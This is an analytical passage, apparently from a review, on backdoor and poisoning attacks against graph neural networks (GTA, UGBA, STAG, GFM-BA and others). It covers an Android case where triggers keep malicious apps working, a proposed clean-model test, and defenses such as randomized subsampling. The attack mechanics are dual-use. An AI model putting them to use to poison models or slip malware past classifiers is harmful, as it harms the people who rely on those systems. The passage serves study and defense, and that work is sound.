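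STAG achieved its high ASRs despite a larger mismatch between the surrogate and the victims. Its surrogate was a five-layer GCN, while the victims' encoders were attention-based graph transformers with three or twelve layers. STAG's attacker supplies the text encoder whose embeddings both the surrogate and the victim learn to match, an advantage that TRAP's and UGBA's attackers lack. This shared reference may make the two models' graph embeddings more alike than those of independently trained models.

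Lin, Gao and colleagues use a bound to justify including distance in STAG's similarity measure. If $\phi$ is the victim's unknown processing step after the graph encoder and never stretches distances by more than a factor of $K$, then

$$\|\phi(a) - \phi(b)\|_2 \le K\,\|a - b\|_2$$

for any embeddings $a$ and $b$. For example, if a triggered node's embedding is 0.3 away from the target and $K$ is 2, their outputs are at most 0.6 apart. The bound does not guarantee success, because $K$ is unknown and the attacker can only measure the distance on the surrogate.

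### What the attacker has to see

With a generator, unlike a fixed trigger, the attacker needs information about each target before making its trigger. The amount of information varies widely. UGBA's attacker needs only the node's features, so the computation does not grow with the graph. TRAP's attacker needs a gradient for every pair of nodes, or about 305,000 pairs for an average WinMal graph of 782 nodes.

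In STAG, the generator and the language model both use the target's text. The threat model also lets the attacker insert the fixed phrase into that text. In the formal objective, the attacker attaches only the subgraph at test time, so the phrase may not be necessary. If the phrase is necessary, the attacker needs permission to edit the target's text, which might belong to someone else.

Even public inputs can have private features. A bank might describe an account by its payment history, which only the bank can see. The attacker needs the feature values that the bank's model receives, or at least a good estimate of them.

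An error in these numbers can make an adaptive trigger fail. In the earlier example of a GNN that averages two features, a target with feature 2 needed a trigger with feature 8 to reach an average of 5. If the attacker mistakenly thinks the target's feature is 4, the generator produces a trigger with feature 6, and the average is 4 instead of 5. A fixed trigger avoids this error but cannot adjust to the target.

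The papers on GTA, TRAP, UGBA and GFM-BA do not test attackers who have noisy measurements of the target's features, or node-classification attackers who see only part of the victim's training graph. UGBA's main experiment comes closest, because it hides the targets from the attacker during training. But the victim doesn't train on those nodes either, so the attacker has the whole training graph. At attack time, the generator receives each target's exact features. In graph classification, GTA's attacker does work from a small sample of the user's data.

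Missing edges would probably hurt UGBA less than GTA at attack time, since UGBA's generator does not use edges. They could still make UGBA's surrogate less accurate and lead the attacker to choose worse nodes to poison.

### What the attacker has to be able to change

A generator outputs node features and edges, and the attacker has to find or create real content that matches them. In a citation network, this could mean writing papers whose texts produce the required features. STAG chooses the closest match from several readable texts, while UGBA's experiments insert the generated features directly.

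Xi and colleagues discuss the problem for systems that convert other data, such as programs, into graphs. Sometimes the attacker can check on the graph itself whether a change is allowed. If a differentiable function $\rho$ measures how well a graph obeys the rules, the attacker can add the penalty

$$\ell_{\text{reg}}(g_t) = \mathbb{E}_{G}\; \Delta\big(\rho(G),\, \rho(m_{g_t}(G))\big)$$

where $m_{g_t}(G)$ is the graph with the trigger and $\Delta$ measures how far apart the two scores are. Otherwise, the attacker can allow only changes that are known to be safe.

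Sometimes the graph does not contain enough information for this check. For example, an attacker can't tell from the structure of a malicious PDF whether its network functions still work. The attacker then has to convert the altered graph back into a file and test that. If either step is not differentiable, Xi and colleagues suggest a trial-and-error search with reinforcement learning, which would require redesigning GTA.

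In the Android case study, the attacker makes only safe changes. The dataset, AndroZoo, contains 211 harmless and malicious apps. A program called Soot turns each app into a call graph, whose nodes are functions and whose edges are calls between them. After inserting the trigger, the attacker uses Soot to turn the graph back into an app.

The attacker has to keep every existing call and can add calls only from external functions that they control. Those calls may go to other external functions or to internal functions that only read data. A mask $M$ can enforce such rules:

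$$A_{\text{new}} = M \odot A + (1 - M) \odot \tilde{A}$$

Here $A$ contains the original calls, $\tilde{A}$ contains the generator's proposed calls, and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. As in GTA's feature mask, 1 keeps the original and 0 accepts the proposal. Suppose function 1 calls function 2, and the attacker may add a call from 1 to 3 but not from 2 to 3. The generator proposes deleting the first call and adding both others. With mask entries of 1, 0 and 1, the original call stays, the permitted call appears, and the forbidden one does not. (Xi and colleagues' description of the case study sets the entries for permitted calls to 1, which would block them under this formula, so it is probably a slip.)

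In one version of the experiment, each function's features identify important system functions, and the attacker can change only the calls. In the other, each function has 40 features, and the attacker can also increase 15 of them, which count how often particular instructions occur. The table compares these restricted attacks with versions of GTA that do not have to produce a working app.

| What the attacker changes | ASR, unrestricted | ASR, working apps | Clean accuracy drop, unrestricted | Clean accuracy drop, working apps |
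|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls | 97.2% | 94.3% | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| Calls and features | 100% | 96.2% | 0.9 | 1.9 |

The restrictions lowered the ASR by less than four points. When the team checked the altered apps, the added calls were still there and the affected functions ran without crashes or errors.

The experiment was small, however. Every percentage in the table fits a test set of 106 apps, half of the dataset, so the restrictions would have reduced the number of successful attacks by only three or four. A random half would contain about 55 apps from outside the target class. If the ASR was calculated on all 106, it included apps already in the target class, which inflated all four rates.

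Xi and colleagues also chose the smaller class as the target but do not say whether it was the malicious or the harmless one. A malware author needs malicious apps to pass as harmless, so the result would be less relevant if the attack made harmless apps pass as malicious. The experiment limited how the attacker could change an app, but the attacker still controlled the GNN.

Xi and colleagues acknowledge that such attacks may be impractical in other areas. People cannot easily alter their fingerprints to match a generated graph. A generated molecular graph may not correspond to any compound that exists, and it is hard to check whether it does.

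On a social network, an attacker may control only a few accounts, and ordinary changes in the network can undo the trigger's effect. Suppose a GNN averages a user with two friends and one trigger account, so the trigger contributes a quarter of the result. If the user then makes eight more friends, the trigger's share drops to one-twelfth. Four of the seven datasets in Xi and colleagues' experiments come from these three areas, and the attacks altered those graphs directly.

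## Is a generated trigger a backdoor or an adversarial example?

An attacker with no access to training can sometimes fool a GNN by adding the right nodes to its input. Such an input is an adversarial example, and it exploits a weakness the model picked up in ordinary training. A backdoor exists only because someone tampered with the model or its training data. Generated triggers can be hard to classify because the generator is trained to produce whatever changes the prediction, so its triggers might also fool a model that nobody has tampered with.

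Zhang and colleagues distinguish backdoor attacks from adversarial examples partly because a backdoor attack uses the same trigger for every test graph, while adversarial examples need a different optimized change for each graph. This rule fits their own attack but not later ones. It would exclude GTA and UGBA only because their triggers vary, and it would count as a backdoor GCBA's "natural backdoor", a fixed trigger that works on an unaltered encoder.

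Speed does not distinguish backdoors from adversarial examples either. *Unnoticeable Backdoor Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* lists the ability to attack a new node without a new optimization as an advantage of backdoors, but a generator trained against a clean model would have the same advantage.

The better criterion is whether the attack depends on the tampering. Yang and colleagues' two conditions for a backdoor leave this out, so a targeted adversarial example against an accurate model satisfies both. A third condition would exclude it:

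$$f_{\text{clean}}(x_i + \Delta_i) \neq y_t$$

Here $f_{\text{clean}}$ is a model trained the same way but without the tampering. It should not assign the triggered input to the target class.

### The clean-model test

No attack will meet this condition for every input, so the practical test compares rates. The researcher gives the same triggered inputs to the backdoored model and to a clean one, then subtracts:

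$$\text{backdoor's contribution} = \text{ASR}_{\text{backdoored}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{clean}}$$

If a generator's triggers succeed 95% of the time on the backdoored model and 20% on the clean one, the tampering added 75 percentage points to the success rate. It added only 5 if the clean model's rate is 90%. A small difference doesn't rule out a backdoor, because when triggers already fool the clean model, the success rate can't rise much further.

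The triggers have to be the same for the backdoored and clean models. Training a new generator against the clean model tests instead whether the attacker needed to tamper at all. For a pretrained GNN, the clean model is the original encoder with a classifier the user trains in the usual way.

### Triggers in training, in testing or in both

Zhang and colleagues ran the clean-model test on their random fixed triggers. They also ran the reverse case, training the model on triggered graphs and testing it on graphs without a trigger. The table shows how often the model assigned graphs from other classes to the target class. COLLAB has three classes, and the other two datasets have two each.

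| Where the trigger appears | Bitcoin | Twitter | COLLAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 40% | 19% | 25% |
| Training graphs only | 45% | 28% | 37% |
| Test graphs only | 51% | 24% | 52% |
| Both | 78% | 82% | 75% |

Subtracting the third row from the fourth gives the backdoor's contribution, which is 27 points on Bitcoin, 58 on Twitter and 23 on COLLAB. The attacks have similar ASRs on all three datasets, but the backdoor contributes more than twice as much on Twitter as on either of the others.

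Even these differences overstate how well the models learned the trigger, because the backdoored models also favored the target class without it. On COLLAB, adding the trigger to test graphs raised the rate of target-class predictions by 27 points on the clean model (from 25% to 52%) and by 38 on the backdoored one (from 37% to 75%). The backdoor made the trigger only 11 points more effective. The same calculation gives 22 points on Bitcoin and 49 on Twitter.

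Zhang and colleagues attribute the results in the second and third rows to a loss of accuracy. With two classes, any misclassified graph from the other class ends up in the target class. On COLLAB, the target class has the most training graphs, 1,589 of 3,321, so the model tends to misclassify graphs into it.

The COLLAB trigger was large, rewiring 15 nodes in graphs that average 73. The attacker drew it at random, without using any model, yet it still doubled the clean model's rate. A generator that optimizes its triggers to produce the target class could plausibly raise that rate much more, so the clean-model test matters even more for generated triggers than for random ones.

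### A reading of GTA's retention loss

GTA's printed equations, taken literally, describe an attack that never changes the model. The retention loss for graph classification measures only how far the model's embeddings of clean graphs have moved from the original ones. That distance is zero, its minimum, at the original parameters $\theta_\circ$. Training starts there, so gradient descent leaves the model unchanged. The attack loss does include triggered graphs, but the attacker uses it to update only the generator. The result would be an unaltered GNN and a generator of adversarial examples.

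The node-classification version has the same problem. Its retention loss does contain the trigger, but it covers only nodes that the trigger cannot affect, so the original parameters already reproduce the original predictions for those nodes.

The attack that Xi and colleagues actually ran was probably different. In their conference slides, they call the relevant step "backdoor poisoning". The attacker inserts triggers into graphs outside the target class and trains the GNN on the poisoned set. The slides describe the retention loss as the loss of the GNN and don't restrict it to clean graphs.

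The released code, *GraphBackdoor*, also trains the model on triggers. It first trains a clean model and makes a copy. In the first round, the generators train against this copy while it is still clean, so they are learning to make adversarial examples. The copy then trains on triggered and clean graphs, with the two groups weighted equally in the loss. By default, only a tenth of the training graphs get triggers, so each triggered graph counts about nine times as much as a clean one.

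The published results also suggest that the parameters changed. In node classification, GTA lowered accuracy by 0.9 points on Bitcoin and 2.4 on Facebook, measured on nodes beyond the trigger's reach. An unchanged model would have made the same predictions on those nodes, so the drop should have been zero, unless the original accuracy was measured on a different set of nodes. Taking more retention steps per generator update also reduced both the attack's success and the accuracy drop, which could not have happened if the parameters had stayed the same.

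GTA therefore probably does plant a backdoor, but it is unclear how much of the attack's success depends on that backdoor. The Neural Cleanse defense gave similar results for GTA's model and a clean one, which could mean the backdoor was either well hidden or small. It may have been well hidden because GTA tailors its triggers to individual graphs, which could leave no single shortcut to detect. It may have been small because the generator contributed more to the attack, so the model had to change less.

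The *GraphBackdoor* code keeps the clean model in memory but tests only the altered copy on triggered graphs. Testing the clean model on them too would take only one more call to the evaluation function.

### Indirect evidence from poisoning and repair

In the budget test on OGB-arxiv, GTA's ASR rose from 37.4% with 80 poisoned nodes to 94.8% with 2,400. The amount of poisoning would not matter if generated triggers worked equally well on clean models, so the rise suggests that much of the higher figure came from the victim's training. But *Unnoticeable Backdoor Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* notes that an attacker can train a generator using gradients from the poisoned nodes alone. If GTA's generator was trained that way, more poisoned nodes would also have made it better at fooling any model.

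Zhang, Ma and Dai's clean-label tests suggest instead that UGBA's triggers act as adversarial examples. When they restricted UGBA to nodes already in the target class, tripling the number of poisoned nodes on Pubmed barely raised its ASR. A trigger that fools clean models would produce this result, but so would a backdoor that the model had already learned as well as it could from the first 100 nodes.

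GCBA comes closer to a direct test. Its poisoned trigger succeeded only 7.4% of the time on an encoder that had never trained on it, while its natural backdoor, a trigger optimized against a clean encoder, reached 98.5% on Cora. Both triggers are fixed, so these results provide little evidence about generators, but they show that dependence on poisoning can vary greatly within one family of attacks.

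The GraphNAD defense, which repairs backdoored models, cut GTA's ASR on PROTEINS from 95.5% to 1.5%. If the repaired model resembles a clean one, nearly all of GTA's success there depended on the backdoor. However, the repaired model still misclassified more than a quarter of clean graphs, so 1.5% seems low even for graphs without a trigger. The repair may have biased the model against the target class, which would make it less like a clean model.

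### UGBA and node-injection attacks

Dai and colleagues compared UGBA with TDGIA and AGIA, two evasion attacks that also add nodes to a graph but do not poison the training data. TDGIA uses weak points in the graph's structure to choose where to connect the new nodes, then optimizes the new nodes' features. AGIA uses gradients to optimize both the features and the connections. They tested the attacks on a GCN with edge pruning and two GNNs designed to resist attacks, RobustGCN and GNNGuard.

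| Dataset | Victim | TDGIA | AGIA | UGBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr | GCN with pruning | 77.0% | 77.2% | 99.9% |
| | RobustGCN | 78.6% | 78.6% | 99.2% |
| | GNNGuard | 55.7% | 56.0% | 99.9% |
| OGB-arxiv | GCN with pruning | 66.2% | 66.3% | 94.1% |
| | RobustGCN | 73.9% | 74.0% | 95.4% |
| | GNNGuard | 42.3% | 42.6% | 96.9% |

UGBA did better in every comparison, by 21 to 55 points. Dai and colleagues point out that the attacker gained this advantage by poisoning only 160 of the 169,343 nodes in the OGB-arxiv graph.

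The three attacks also generate their nodes differently, so the gap doesn't measure how much the poisoning contributed. For instance, UGBA's generator has a similarity penalty designed to get past pruning, and that penalty might also help it against a clean model. The team did not attach UGBA's triggers to nodes classified by a clean model, which would have been needed to isolate the effect of the poisoning.

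The evasion scores are also hard to interpret because Dai and colleagues do not specify whether TDGIA and AGIA had to produce the target class or just any wrong class. If any wrong class counted, much of the attacks' success would be ordinary error, since a pruned GCN trained on clean data already misclassifies about 38% of nodes on OGB-arxiv and 58% on Flickr. That might explain why the two attacks have nearly identical scores in all six rows. In that case, readers could learn little from the table about how easily an attacker can force a chosen label on a clean model.

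The random triggers don't supply the missing baseline either. They had an ASR of 0% on Flickr, so the models almost never chose the target class by accident. But a model that ignores random nodes may still be vulnerable to optimized ones, so this result doesn't show that all of UGBA's 97.4% on that dataset comes from the backdoor.

### GFM-BA's "latent backdoor"

GFM-BA, the attack with 500 possible destinations, is the clearest case because it leaves the pretrained encoder unchanged. The victim's model is the clean model, so the subtraction gives exactly zero, and by this test GFM-BA produces adversarial examples.

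*Towards Effective, Stealthy, and Persistent Backdoor Attacks Targeting Graph Foundation Models* instead describes the attack as activating "latent backdoor logic" already present in the encoder. This wording is defensible because, to a user, the attack is much the same as a planted backdoor. The attacker prepares the generator before anyone builds a downstream system, keeps it secret, and can then use it on any node to get a chosen label, while the model otherwise behaves normally.

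The paper applies a different standard to CrossBA, arguing that the attack "degenerates" into adversarial evasion because the attacker can't choose the label. This fairly describes the result, since the attacker gets a wrong label but not necessarily a useful one. However, choosing the label does not make an attack a backdoor, because adversarial examples can also target a particular class. CrossBA retrains the encoder to respond to its trigger, so it has the better claim to being called a backdoor if the trigger fails on the original encoder.

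The paper also speaks of "anchoring" the backdoor to parameters that fine-tuning barely changes, although the attacker does not write anything into those parameters. The supporting proposition concerns inputs. Let $J(X)$ be the matrix that describes how the output for input $X$ responds to small parameter changes, and let $\Delta\Theta$ be one such change. The proposition states that

$$\Delta\Theta \in \bigcup_X \ker J(X) \quad\Rightarrow\quad J(X)\,\Delta\Theta = 0 \ \text{ for some } X$$

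The kernel, $\ker J(X)$, contains the parameter changes that have no first-order effect on the output for $X$. The left side already means that $\Delta\Theta$ belongs to the kernel for at least one input, so the right side restates it. The proposition does not show that such an input can also carry a working trigger. If the method works as intended, the generator finds triggers that keep working when the encoder changes slightly. This property is useful for an adversarial example too.

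### What a defender can remove

A defender can remove a backdoor by undoing the tampering, for example by replacing the model with a trusted copy or retraining it without the poisoned data. A trusted copy of the encoder doesn't help against GFM-BA because it is identical to the one under attack. Retraining from scratch might stop the existing triggers from working, but an attacker who obtained the new encoder could train another generator.

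The clean-model rate is also the ASR to expect after a successful repair. If a generator's triggers fool a clean model 30% of the time, removing the backdoor completely would still leave an ASR of about 30%. A defender who expected zero would wrongly conclude that part of the backdoor had survived.

Defenses that act on the input can work in both cases. Zhang and colleagues tested randomized subsampling, a form of randomized smoothing. It makes copies of the graph, keeps a random selection of node pairs in each, and removes any edges between the other pairs. The model then labels each copy, and the most common label becomes the final prediction. A small trigger is missing from most copies, so it can't change the result, whether or not the model has a backdoor.

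Suppose the graph has $s$ node pairs, each copy keeps $z$ of them, and at least a share $p$ of the copies of the clean graph receive the winning label. A trigger that changes $R$ pairs cannot change the result if

$$\binom{s-R}{z} \Big/ \binom{s}{z} \;>\; 1.5 - p$$

The left side is the share of copies that contain none of the changed pairs. For a graph with five nodes, $s$ is 10. If each copy keeps two pairs and the trigger changes one, the left side is 36/45, or 0.8, and the guarantee holds when $p$ is above 0.7. A three-node trigger can change three pairs, which lowers the left side to 0.47. The guarantee would then require $p$ to exceed 1, which is impossible.

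On Twitter, this defense lowered the ASR by 39 points when the trigger had 20% as many nodes as the average graph, and clean accuracy fell by only two points. When the trigger had 30% as many nodes, the defense lowered the ASR by less than one point. The guarantee never covered triggers as large as 10% of the average graph. It also applies only to changed edges among existing nodes, so it does not cover the features that GTA alters or the nodes that UGBA adds.
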